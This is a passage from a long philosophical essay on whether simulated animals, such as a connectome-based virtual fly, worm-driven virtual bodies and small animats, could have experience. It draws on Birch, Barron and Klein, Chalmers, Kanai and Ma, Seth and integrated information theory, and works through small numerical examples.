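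This is a good defence of the bees, but it relies on the difference between behaviour that evolved and behaviour that somebody designed, and much of what a virtual fly does was designed. A programmer could make a simulated bee act optimistic with one rule that shortens its hesitation after unexpected sugar, and we would learn nothing about its mood from watching it follow that rule.

### Barron and Klein on the insect brain

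A case for insect experience can also start from what the brain does. When a fly turns left, everything it sees sweeps to the right. To steer, it has to separate this movement from the movement of things around it. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, Barron and Klein (2016) argue that structures in the vertebrate midbrain solve such problems by simulating the moving animal in its surroundings, and that representing the world from the animal's own point of view is sufficient for experience. Parts of the insect brain, including the central complex, do a similar job, so they conclude that insects have the capacity for experience too.

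The claim that a midbrain simulation is enough for experience is the step most open to doubt. Much of the evidence for this comes from children born with most of their cortex missing or damaged, whose carers report that they recognise people and respond to them with emotion. But these children usually have some cortex left. Birch adds that some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, although their midbrain is intact and they can still guess what is there better than chance. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that human experience requires the cortex and rejects the comparison with insects.

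Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, now describe the relevant process more abstractly. A foraging bee has to weigh nectar against pollen, hunger against danger, and a nearby flower against a long flight home. To do so, its brain must combine, in a common form, what it senses, what its body needs and what it has learned about the value of things. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface, and in insects they locate it in the central complex and the mushroom bodies, working together.

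Klein and Barron do not think that every creature or machine that chooses between actions has such an interface. In the worm *C. elegans*, hunger and other drives seem to operate in parallel and inhibit one another, without being combined in a common form. Room-cleaning robots map and navigate their surroundings, but they probably do not solve the problem in the right way either. Klein and Barron leave open whether any non-biological system does.

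This argument gives us something to look for in a connectome model besides its behaviour. The brain model in Eon's fly includes the wiring of the central complex and the mushroom bodies. But the fly has no hunger and does not learn the value of anything, so it lacks two of the ingredients the interface is supposed to combine. Even someone who accepts Barron and Klein's case for consciousness in living flies has little reason to extend it to this simulated one.

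### The same inference with a simulated fly

The inference from people to animals relies on facts about people, and those facts are the same whether we are studying a living fly or a simulated one. For example, if trace conditioning goes with experience in people, that is still true of people when the question is about a program.

Eon's simulated fly shows none of the three abilities in Birch's cluster, because each involves learning, and the connections in the fly's brain model never change. It walks, grooms and eats, but these are not abilities that people have mainly when they are conscious of what they are doing. Nobody has shown that the version that plays *Doom* has any of the three abilities either.

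The argument from common descent is weaker, because a simulated fly has no ancestors. We also know much of why it behaves like a fly, since people chose its inputs, its outputs and the way its legs move to produce that behaviour. Under Tye's rule, we should withdraw the inference when we have reason to think that something else causes the behaviour. For the trained parts of a simulated fly, the modellers describe such a reason in their methods, whereas critics have to argue that one exists for a living fly.

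A connectome model keeps an indirect link to common descent, because its wiring comes from a real fly, and flies and people share ancestors. The link covers only the copied parts and is only as good as the copy.

### The gaming problem

Birch worries most about markers in language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he calls it entirely reasonable to infer experience from behaviour in animals that evolved as we did and have nervous systems quite like ours. With a language model, he says, we do not know whether experience requires a biological nervous system, and we also face the gaming problem, because developers trained the model to imitate people. In *Worry About Sentient AI*, he told Strickland that nobody has to worry about a mouse having studied what people find persuasive.

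A system can game a marker of experience without intending to deceive. A virtual fly has read nothing and has no reason to persuade anyone, but the controller of the 2025 whole-body fly earned reward when its movements matched those of living flies. If it had failed, the researchers would have changed the training until it succeeded, and only then published the result. A lifelike gait was therefore almost certain whether or not the controller felt anything, so someone who gave the fly a 20% chance of having experience before watching it walk should still give it 20% afterwards.

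The gaming problem is that a system may show signs of feeling because it has learned to imitate them. This does not make the system less likely to be conscious. Parents teach children to say "ouch", and children still feel pain. But it does mean we have to look for evidence beyond the imitated behaviour.

### Identical behaviour from a stored list

Suppose a simulated organism behaved exactly like a living fly in every possible situation. The two would be functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. An old thought experiment, which the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981, suggests that functional equivalence to a creature with experience does not guarantee experience.

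Suppose someone runs a perfect fly model through every possible sequence of sensory signals, up to a certain length, and records what it does after each. They then replace the model with a program that only looks up responses in this table. When sugar touches the virtual leg, the program finds the row for all the signals received so far and carries out the movement recorded there. The virtual fly extends its proboscis at exactly the right moment, but hardly anyone believes that looking up a row in a table feels like tasting sugar.

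Computational functionalists can agree, because looking up an answer is a different computation from working it out. If working out the answers produced any experience, it happened while someone was filling in the table.

Nobody could build such a table for a fly. Suppose the fly had only two on/off signals, one for sugar and one for dust, giving four possible inputs at each step. At 67 steps per second, the table would need 4^67, or about 2 × 10^40, rows to cover every one-second history. At about a second and a quarter, it would need more rows than there are atoms in the Earth. So if a machine of ordinary size responds sensibly to whatever we do to it for several minutes, it cannot be using a complete table and must be computing its responses, though we still do not know how.

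A video of a simulated fly shows what it did in one sequence of events, and a stored recording could reproduce that perfectly. We can rule out a recording by interacting with the simulation, but a very simple creature could still be controlled by a lookup table. For example, an animat with two on/off sensors and four on/off internal units has 2^6 = 64 possible states, so a table with 64 rows can specify what it does next in each. If the animat catches falling blocks well, we cannot tell from watching it whether a network of connected units or the table controls it.

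### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a simulated animal can walk without a model of its own brain. They put a network based on a worm's connectome in control of a virtual fly's body and got it to walk. A reviewer for the journal eLife described the paper's main aim as countering Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly.

The researchers simulated all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and they used the chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits. They didn't train any of these values. The body's 148 sensors measured the angles of the legs and body and how quickly they changed. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that responds to a chemical in a real worm might have received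 the angle of a leg joint.

The researchers trained only the decoder, an artificial network that learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. It learned by reinforcement, with rewards when the legs followed the movements of real flies. After training, the virtual fly walked very realistically, with well-coordinated legs and lifelike joint angles.

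A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that their model reveals nothing about worms or flies, and that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They say training can produce lifelike behaviour even when the model's biology is wrong. They also warn that joining an accurate brain to an accurate body can still produce a meaningless model if the connections between them are unrealistic.

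Brunton and colleagues suspect that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder, but they did not test one. One reviewer asked them to replace the worm's network with a random one, shuffle its connections or use a simpler system. Another noted that worms crawl with a regular wave of the body, so the decoder might have relied on a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The network's activity was rhythmic, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to the repeating signals from the legs. A third reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to reproduce with behaviour such as navigating by sight.

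These are fair criticisms of a paper about modelling, but they do not make the gait evidence of experience. If a random network works as well, a lifelike gait shows even less than Brunton and colleagues claim. If the worm's rhythm is necessary, the gait shows that the controller contains a source of rhythm, which worms and flies both have. In either case, someone watching the legs cannot tell whether a fly's brain is controlling them. If living flies have experience and worms do not, two virtual flies could walk identically even though only one of them copied a brain that has experience.

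The third reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that the model was useless if they hadn't known from the start. With a fly's connectome and correctly connected senses, the model would have looked much more credible, but its legs might have moved the same way.

### Behaviour that nobody trained

One way to find out whether a model shares an animal's mechanisms or only imitates its behaviour is to test it on something nobody trained it to do. If it still behaves like the animal, a likely explanation is that the modellers copied the mechanism behind the behaviour. The best reply to sceptics about lifelike behaviour is that, even if it is poor direct evidence of experience in a simulation, it can be good evidence of a mechanism that experience may depend on.

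Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model passed a test of this kind when experiments on living flies confirmed its unexpected prediction about the Ir94e taste neurons. Brunton and colleagues also accept that connectome-based models have predicted some aspects of real neural activity, such as motor rhythms, when constrained by biological measurements.

We can use the earlier example to estimate how much the reply raises the probability that a model has experience. There, a living fly had a 50% chance of having experience and a model had a 20% chance of preserving whatever is responsible, so the model had a 10% chance of having experience. Suppose the model makes a surprising prediction that turns out to be right, and that this was 80% likely if the model preserves what matters for experience and 40% likely if it does not, since a model can get a feeding circuit right and miss everything else.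 The 20% then rises to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 33%, and the probability that the model has experience rises from 10% to about 17%.

For connectome models, the reply works only if the copied network itself produces the behaviour. The feeding response in Eon's fly is decent evidence that the modellers copied a feeding circuit, since shuffling the weights in Shiu and colleagues' model almost always abolished that response. Separately trained controllers produce the fly's gait, so the gait is no evidence that the modellers copied anything from a fly's nervous system.

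Even the feeding response supports only a claim about one route from taste to mouthparts. Nobody thinks this route alone would be enough for experience, and a correct prediction about it is little evidence that the model's central complex works as it should. A much better test would use a connectome model whose connections change according to rules measured in living flies. If that model learned reversals and linked events across a gap in time, without being trained to, it would have abilities from Birch's cluster. The evidence would be stronger if masking removed these abilities together, as it might in a living fly. It would be much weaker if someone had tuned the model until it passed.

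The reply helps little with trained organisms that have no copied nervous system. Suppose a virtual fly that learned to walk on flat ground also recovers from a stumble as real flies do. This would be a success for the training and perhaps for the model of the body, but it could not show that a fly's brain had been copied successfully, because the virtual fly has no copied brain. Training and copying can be combined, however. Turaga's team trained a visual model with copied wiring on a task, not on recordings from living flies, so its close match with those recordings is evidence that the wiring carried over something real.

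Evolved animats are an intermediate case. Selection rewards an animat for catching blocks, so its skill at catching blocks shows only that selection worked. But suppose a population of animats evolved on a navigation task and developed several abilities from Birch's cluster that the scoring did not reward. The gaming problem would hardly apply, and neither would the reply on behalf of copied mechanisms, because animats are not copies of any organism. We would have to argue that creatures facing similar problems had arrived at similar solutions, much as Barron and Klein do for insects and vertebrates. That argument would be only as strong as our reasons for thinking that few other mechanisms could produce the same abilities, and those reasons would be weak for a network of a dozen units.

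### Birch on emulated animals

The origin of behaviour also matters in Birch's discussion of emulations, which are simulations that aim to reproduce an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron. In *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog post about his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch writes that artificial sentience first struck him as a real issue when he learned about OpenWorm. Someone had loaded a version of the simulated worm's nervous system into a Lego robot, which then behaved rather like a worm.

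Birch considers the living worm a priority for further investigation but not a sentience candidate, his term for a system that we have some reason to think may be sentient. If an emulated worm's only claim to be a candidate is that it resembles the living one, its claim can hardly be stronger. But Birch thinks people will probably one day build systems as capable and complex as flies, and he expects these to be new sentience candidates.

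In the book, Birch also considers which research a ban on creating artificial sentience would have to cover. A ban on work with a clear path to sentience candidates would include emulating the nervous system of an animal that is already a candidate. It would also include evolving virtual nervous systems, even very simple ones that their designers assume could not feel anything. Birch leans towards licences and codes of practice instead of a ban. He suggests, among other things, that researchers should immediately and publicly report any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal, so that others can evaluate it. He also sees a possible benefit in emulations, because experiments on them might replace some experiments on living animals, provided that regulators limited what researchers could do to them.

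An emulated mouse and a chatbot might both act as if they were in pain. Birch takes the mouse more seriously because of the computations it might share with a living brain. On this argument, mouse-like behaviour is mainly useful for checking that the computations are right.

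## Whether a running program has the properties it models

A sceptic can accept that an emulated mouse performs the same computations as a living brain and still deny that it feels anything, because a program that models something usually lacks most of that thing's properties. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 when he wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched.

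### Storms and calculators

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that simulating something is sure to produce it only if computation is all it requires. Rain requires water and digestion requires food, so a computer can simulate both without producing either. For example, Eon's simulated fly takes in no sugar when it eats its simulated banana.

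A running program does have some of the properties it models. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds, and that a simulated Atari console really lets you play the game. Seth accepts cases of this kind, agreeing that computers play chess, or at least a version of it, because intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does.

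A simulated fly could have some of the properties it models and lack others. If it found its way back to the banana by adding up its steps and turns, it would really be adding, and it could get the sum wrong. But it would weigh nothing. The storm example will therefore persuade only people who already think experience is more like wetness than like addition, and the calculator example only those who think the opposite.

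People sometimes reply that a simulated storm would at least wet a simulated fly. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defends a careful version of this reply. It argues that simulated water has some of water's effects within the simulation, such as dissolving virtual salt or making a virtual body float. Seth objects that the storm would feel wet to a simulated creature only if computation were enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He is right about the feeling, but virtual rain could make a virtual fly heavier and slower whether or not the fly felt it.

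### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers offered a positive reason in 1995 for thinking that experience goes with organisation and not with material. He asks us to imagine an engineer who gradually replaces a person's brain cells with silicon parts. The argument runs:

1. The engineer can replace any neuron with a silicon part that gives the same output as the neuron for every input.
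2. The engineer can repeat this until the whole brain is silicon. Each part does the same job as before, so the brain's organisation stays the same, and so does everything the person says and does.
3. If the silicon brain has no experience, then the person's experience either vanished at one particular replacement or faded over many.
4. It did not vanish at one replacement, because a single neuron surely cannot make the difference between vivid experience and none.
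5. It did not fade, because a person halfway through would see only a dull pink while sincerely describing a bright red. Nothing would be wrong with their reasoning, yet they would be badly wrong about their own experience.

If this is right, the silicon brain still has experience. In a companion argument, Chalmers imagines switching the person back and forth between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience might change from red to blue and back without the person noticing, which he also finds implausible. He concludes that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, a principle known as organisational invariance.

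Ned Block rejects the fifth step of the argument. If experience depends on living neurons, it fades as they disappear, so calling this implausible assumes that experience does not depend on them. Seth adds that people can undergo a change in experience without experiencing the change. This point is weaker than it seems, because the person in Chalmers's story is wrong about how things look to them now, not only about whether things used to look different.

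Other critics reject the first step. Seth cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who doubt that anything but a living neuron could behave exactly like one. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so what they signal depends partly on their own upkeep. If silicon parts would behave differently, the person's behaviour would change as neurons were replaced, and we would have no reason to insist that their experience stayed the same.

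A defender can still ask us to imagine perfect parts. Seth replies that we learn little about the actual world by imagining something that the laws of nature may forbid. But the critics' examples show only that a neuron is hard to copy. They don't rule out a more detailed copy that includes the nitric oxide and the oxygen compounds.

The argument also doesn't apply directly to a simulated fly. Its fifth premise depends on the person having beliefs about their own experience. A fly may have no such beliefs, so its experience could fade without the fly being wrong about anything. We would have to establish the principle for people and then assume that it also holds for flies.

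Even when applied to people, the argument ends with a brain made of separate silicon parts, connected as the neurons were. Eon's fly runs on an ordinary computer, which calculates the neurons' voltages from numbers in its memory. Someone could accept that the silicon brain would be conscious and still deny that such a calculation preserves the organisation that matters.

### Why a rock does not run the fly program

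We can't apply organisational invariance until we know when two systems share an organisation. Hilary Putnam raised the triviality objection in 1988, arguing that, on a loose enough account of implementation, every ordinary object implements every computation of a certain simple kind.

Suppose a simulated fly walks, stops, grooms and eats. A rock warming in the sun also passes through four states, at 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. If we let these temperatures stand for the fly's four behaviors, in that order, the rock goes through the same sequence as the fly. If going through the sequence were enough to run the program, and running the program were enough for experience, the rock would have whatever experience the fly has. It would also have another organism's experience if we let the temperatures stand for that organism's behaviors.

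The usual answer is that a program also determines what would have happened with different inputs. The fly would have skipped the grooming and gone straight to the banana if virtual dust had not landed on it. The rock would have reached 22 degrees with or without dust. To run the fly program, a system must have this counterfactual structure, which means it must go through the right states for every possible input, not only the ones it received.

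This rules out the rock, but some complicated object might still have the right transitions under a clever enough code. Seth reports a worry of this kind from the philosopher Derek Shiller, who discusses a bucket of water whose parts, if divided up in the right way, briefly match the organisation of a brain. Shiller wants to count only parts that play their roles through their own causal powers. He thinks current neural network models fail this requirement.

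Counterfactual structure also creates a puzzle, which Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. Applied to the fly program, the puzzle involves two machines. One replays a recording of everything the program did during one run. The other is a complete fly simulator, which stays switched off until an input differs from the original run and then takes over. Together they respond correctly to every input. But if no input differs, the simulator never switches on, and it is hard to see how the presence of an inactive machine could determine whether the system has experience.

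Kanai and Ma answer that counterfactuals count only if they depend on components that are helping to produce the system's present state. The idle simulator isn't helping, so it adds nothing. This is reasonable for a spare machine, but the same reasoning seems to exclude almost the whole simulated fly brain. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar activated fewer than 1% of the neurons, and deleting the rest would not have changed the run. One could reply that the silent neurons do help, because the program still reads and updates their voltages, or one could accept that they contribute nothing to what a fly tastes at that moment.

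### Kanai and Ma's four relations

Kanai, a neuroscientist at the company Araya in Tokyo, and Ma, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, think people in the dispute about storms fail to distinguish four ways one system can correspond to another.

| Relation | What it requires | Example with a fly |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the system's states as standing for those of the fly | A list of numbers that a researcher reads as the spikes of a fly's neurons |
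| Implementation | The system's states follow one another as the fly's do, for every relevant input | A machine that matches the fly's transitions, but only under an observer's elaborate code |
| Intrinsic realisation | The matching states are also real distinctions within the system, which affect what it does | A machine with a separate physical variable for each neuron, where changing one changes the others as it would in the fly |
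| Duplication | The system also has the fly's physical make-up | A second living fly with the same cells in the same arrangement |

They hold that experience depends on intrinsic realisation, if it depends on computation at all. External simulation is not enough, because it depends on an observer, and duplication is more than experience requires. They think the storm analogy is persuasive because people mistake a failure to duplicate for a failure to realise.

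They also had to decide what counts as the same organisation. In earlier work, they defined two states of a system as the same if every possible series of future inputs would produce the same outputs from both. This definition did not depend on anyone's labels, but it made a lookup table equivalent to a brain with the same outputs. They now consider it too weak for consciousness.

One of their examples, a device with two on/off switches, X and Y, shows what it misses. At every tick, X takes the value that Y had, and Y takes the value that X had, flipped if an input signal is on:

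x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

Here u is the input, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. Only X is visible from outside. If both switches start at 0 and the input is on for the first tick only, X takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and then keeps alternating.

An engineer could get the same outputs from a long row of components, with a new X and a new Y for every tick, each calculated once from the previous pair. A table of stored outputs could also produce them. If the row and the table are long enough, someone who can only change the input and watch X could not tell the three devices apart.

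Suppose that both switches are at 0, there is no input, and someone jams Y at 1. In the original device, X goes to 1 at the next tick and stays there. The row has no single Y to jam. If we force one of its copies to 1, X starts to alternate. To hold X at 1, we would have to force every later copy too. The table has nothing corresponding to Y.

Kanai and Ma therefore compare systems by what would happen to their internal states and outputs if someone interfered with any of the relevant parts. By this standard, the device with two switches differs from the row and the table. They leave it to theories of consciousness to settle whether this difference matters for experience. For example, it would matter under a theory on which experience requires feedback.

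### What their theorem proves

The theorem itself is short. Write K for a system's intrinsic organisation, and Q for a property such as having experience. Assume that Q depends only on K, so that Q = F(K) for some rule F. If a machine M realises the organisation of a brain B, then K(M) and K(B) have the same structure, and

Q(M) = F(K(M)) = F(K(B)) = Q(B).

So the machine has experience if and only if the brain does. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions. The substantive task is defining "the same organisation". They do not claim to have shown that experience depends only on organisation, or that any existing computer has the organisation of a brain.

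No simulation will match a brain exactly, so the claim that the same organisation produces the same experience needs an approximate version. Suppose the simulation's organisation differs from the brain's by less than some amount ε, and differences in organisation produce differences in experience at most L times as large. Then the experiences differ by less than L × ε. If experience is either present (1) or absent (0), a model of a creature that has experience will also have it when L × ε is no more than 1. Nobody knows L, even for people, and if it is very large, a tiny modelling error could make a large difference to experience.

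The result makes it harder to dismiss a program just by calling it a simulation. Kanai and Ma say a critic now has to name something that experience requires and the program lacks. But the theorem gives no reason to accept that Q depends only on K, and the critic can fairly ask for one. The critic may also suspect that an outside observer still has to decide which physical states count as which computational ones. Kanai and Ma deny this, but they accept that their criteria can allow several ways of dividing up one system, at different scales, and that they have no rule for choosing among them.

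### Testing the connectome fly

Kanai and Ma require a real physical process, and a computer running Eon's fly meets this condition. It stores a value for each model neuron's voltage and physically computes the next values from the present ones. A file containing the connectome fails the condition because it is stored on a disk without being run.

It is undecided whether the states are the computer's own. The stored voltage of MN9, the neuron that lifts the proboscis, makes a real difference, because raising it past the threshold would make MN9 fire, whatever anyone called that number. The present voltages, inputs and signals in transit also determine the next voltages, which is another of Kanai and Ma's criteria. But we could also describe the same machine in terms of its transistors, and a transistor that helps to calculate MN9 now may help to calculate a leg joint a moment later. Kanai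 and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer qualifies. Under integrated information theory, which is concerned with the causal structure of the hardware, it does not. Kanai and Ma reply that starting from the hardware's units is itself an outsider's choice.

The simulated fly fails the condition that its states change as a living fly's do, since about 9% of the checkable predictions from Shiu and colleagues' model were wrong. The approximate theorem might allow errors this large, but we cannot tell without knowing L.

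The match between Eon's fly and a living fly fails more clearly under conditions other than those in the video. A living fly learns to avoid a smell that an experimenter repeatedly pairs with an electric shock, but Eon's fly cannot learn. Kanai and Ma require a match across all the relevant interventions, so behaving like a living fly in the video is not enough.

The remaining condition is that the simulation must include everything within the boundary of the original system, which may extend to parts of the body and the environment. If experience depends only on brain activity, leaving out the nerve cord and the gut may not matter, as long as the brain receives the right signals. If hunger is part of the organisation that experience depends on, Eon's fly fails this condition too. We cannot determine whether a simulation meets it until we have a theory of consciousness that specifies the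 boundary.

Eon's fly therefore does not realise a living fly's organisation, and the theorem does not apply to it. This does not show that the simulated fly feels nothing, since systems with different organisations might both have experience, as flies and people may. Kanai and Ma write that a simulation "fails" if it does not realise the relevant organisation, but their theorem shows only that such a simulation does not inherit experience from that original.

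Even a perfect match to a living fly would not guarantee experience, since flies may have none. The theorem also does not help with an animat, which has no original organism to match.

### Seth's case for living things

Seth's candidate for Kanai and Ma's missing ingredient is life. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems have experience, though not necessarily all of them do. He doesn't require life to be carbon-based.

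Seth's argument starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals do not fit. He thinks that what we experience is the content of these guesses. Some of them are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. This could explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas an object we see just appears to be in a certain place.

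On this account, experience is rooted in the regulation that keeps an animal alive, which occurs even in single cells. A neuron uses energy to maintain its structure and continually rebuilds its own parts. Biologists call a system that produces itself in this way autopoietic. A computer, like a car factory, does not build itself.

Engineers separate a computer's program from its hardware so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth sees no such separation in a brain. The molecular activity that keeps a neuron alive also affects when it fires, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat this biology as mere support for a computation.

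In the standard theory of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, only the order of the steps matters, not their timing. Someone could pause Eon's fly for a weekend between two of its 15-millisecond cycles, and it would go on to eat the banana exactly as it would have without the pause. A living fruit fly would die if its metabolism stopped for that long. If experience is a continuous process like metabolism, then a series of calculations in the right order might describe it without producing it. A functionalist will reply that the paused fly would not notice the gap.

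Seth's view also raises a problem for the living fly in Kanai and Ma's comparison. Kanai and Ma require a system's present states and inputs to determine what happens next at the chosen level of description. Voltages and pending signals do this in Shiu and colleagues' program because the modellers wrote it that way. In a living fly, a neuron's next voltage may also depend on nitric oxide, temperature and the state of the cell's metabolism. If so, the fly has no self-contained organisation at the level of neurons for a program to match, and the modellers would have to model the chemistry too. Seth mentions recent measures of such self-containment, so researchers may be able to test how far it holds in real brains.

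### Replies to Seth

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts biological naturalism but not the idea that living things act mainly to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in his den catching whatever walks past. Staying there would minimize surprises, but he has to leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea in response to environmental cues, and a coral never finds out whether the timing was good. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception serves action, rather than the reverse.

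If he is right, Seth loses much of his explanation of why life should matter for experience in particular. A biological naturalist could still point to metabolism and self-maintenance, but would need a new account of how they give rise to feelings.

Kleiner raises a more general worry in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. Most of the properties Seth discusses do not seem unique to living things. Engineers already make chips that work in continuous time, and they could in principle build machines that maintain themselves. If biological naturalists say exactly which properties matter, someone may soon build a machine that has them. If they keep switching to whatever properties machines still lack, their theory merely reflects the current limits of machines.

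One of Seth's own examples supports Kleiner. Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to find useful configurations for real computer chips. Some of the chips worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on room temperature. Their function was inseparable from their material, which Seth also says of brains, but nobody would call the chips alive.

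Kleiner proposes defending biological naturalism by defining it as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms capable of experience. If that is true, no engineer could build a conscious machine from a specification. But this definition makes the view very hard to develop, since a biologist who wrote down exactly what matters would refute it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) asks whether self-maintenance is necessary for consciousness or just a feature of the route evolution happened to take. Seth points out that every creature we know to have experience is alive. But these creatures also all share a common ancestor and have brains that process information, so the pattern fits several theories equally well.

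In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism. One allows that machines may lack experience because they cannot do everything conscious animals do. The other denies experience even to a machine that matches an animal in every important psychological respect. He objects that the second has to give up the plausible idea that consciousness plays an important role in how a mind works. The objection does not apply to someone who thinks no program could ever match a living fly so closely, but that is a prediction about engineering that better models could prove wrong.

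### Adding a simulated metabolism

Eon's fly has no energy store, but a programmer could easily add one. The store could hold 100 units, lose one every second, and gain 20 whenever the fly eats. The sugar neurons could respond more strongly as the store empties, and the simulation could stop when the store reaches zero.

A computational functionalist might count this as progress. The fly's feeding would now depend on its needs, and the fly would have a crude version of one of the ingredients Klein and Barron look for. Seth says that virtual bodies and environments should be enough if computation is sufficient for experience.

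On Seth's view, giving a simulated fly an energy store would achieve very little. The store is a number, and the computer is in no danger when that number falls. The fly "dies" at zero only because the programmer wrote that rule, whereas a living fly starves without one. Even a program that tracked every molecule in the fly's body would not break down any sugar, and Seth counts the real material as part of metabolism's function.

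*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues against treating a computer's use of electricity as a metabolism, because the hardware has no interest of its own in whether the program survives. The electricity is also unrelated to what the simulated fly eats, since the computer would need about as much power to simulate a starving fly as a well-fed one.

Seth is more open to robots. A robot fly that had to find a charger before its battery ran down would really need energy, and he accepts that such machines could regulate themselves in a real though non-biological way. But they would not produce their own parts. By his standards, a simple robot with a battery may be closer to having experience than a perfect simulation of a fly's metabolism, and a machine that continually rebuilt itself would be closer still.

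Someone who is unsure whether Seth is right can roughly estimate how much simulated metabolism would raise the chance that a model fly has experience. The earlier example gave the model a 20% chance of preserving whatever is responsible for a living fly's experience. Suppose this came from a 40% chance that computation is enough and, if it is, a 50% chance that the model performs the right computations. With a 50% chance that living flies have experience, the model's chance was 10%. If simulated hunger raises the chance that the model performs the right computations from 50% to 60%, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%. Even a flawless simulation of the whole fly would reach only 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, because better programming cannot make it more likely that computation is enough.

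## How integrated information theory scores a small simulated brain

Integrated information theory gives a reason to doubt that simulations have experiences, and this reason doesn't depend on whether experience requires life. A simulation could match every spike in a fly's brain without giving any physical system the causal power over itself that the brain has. The theory includes a procedure for measuring this power. Nobody can apply it to a network the size of a fly's brain, but researchers have used it on animats, or simulated animals, with no more than a dozen units. Some of these animats performed equally well at the same task but got opposite scores.

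Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his colleagues have revised the theory several times. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) is the standard statement of the current version. The animat studies used older versions, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### From experience to physical systems

Integrated information theory starts from experience itself, whereas most theories of consciousness start from brains or behaviour and ask which features go with experience. Albantakis and colleagues take it as beyond doubt that experience exists, since doubting it is also an experience. They look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, and call these axioms. Most candidate properties fail this test. Experiences usually involve space, the passage of time, a mood and some sense of self,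 but we can conceive of experiences that lack any one of these, and people report such experiences in dreams, in meditation and on drugs.

For each of the five remaining properties, Albantakis and colleagues propose a postulate, a matching requirement on whatever physical system has the experience. They count something as physical if an observer can change it and see that the change affects something else.

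| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the physical system must... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for whoever has it | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is one specific experience | select one specific cause and one specific effect by being in its present state |
| Integration | is a single whole | do this as a whole, so that any way of cutting it loses something |
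| Exclusion | contains what it contains, no less and no more | consist of a definite set of units |
| Composition | has parts that relate to one another | contain smaller groups of units whose own causes and effects can overlap |

Someone who tastes sugar while feeling a breeze has a single experience that includes both. Under the integration postulate, the physical basis of this experience must also be unified, meaning that dividing it would remove some of its causal power.

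Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an inference to a good explanation. It is not a proof, so a reader could agree that experience is unified but doubt that its unity has much to do with cutting a system into parts. They also make the stronger claim that a system has experience if and only if it meets all the postulates. None of the postulates mentions behaviour, senses or a body, so a fly's skill at finding bananas bears on whether it has experience only as a clue to what is inside the fly.

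In IIT 4.0, φs (small phi) measures how irreducible a system is, and so determines which sets of units have experience. Φ (big phi) is the total for all the causes and effects that groups of units within the system specify, and corresponds to how much experience there is. In IIT 3.0, the version used in the block-catching experiments below, Φ measured irreducibility.

### Two units that copy each other

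We can follow the whole procedure with a system of two units, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each unit takes the value the other just had. Kanai and Ma's two-switch device, from the previous section, does this while its input is off.

The researcher begins with a transition table, which lists what the system would do next from every possible state:

| A and B now | A and B next |
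|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To fill in the table, the researcher has to put the units into each state and see what follows, because the system may never reach some states by itself. If it starts at 1, 0, for example, it just alternates between the two middle rows.

Suppose A is on and B is off. The next state will certainly be 0, 1. Someone who knew the table but not the present state would have given this outcome a probability of only 1/4, so the present state makes a difference to what comes next. The previous state must also have been 0, 1, because no other state leads to the present one. The state 0, 1 is therefore both the effect and the cause that the system specifies. In a less predictable system, several next states would be possible, and the effect, under the theory, would be the one with the highest value of p × log₂(p / chance), where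 p is its probability given the present state and chance is its average probability over all possible present states.

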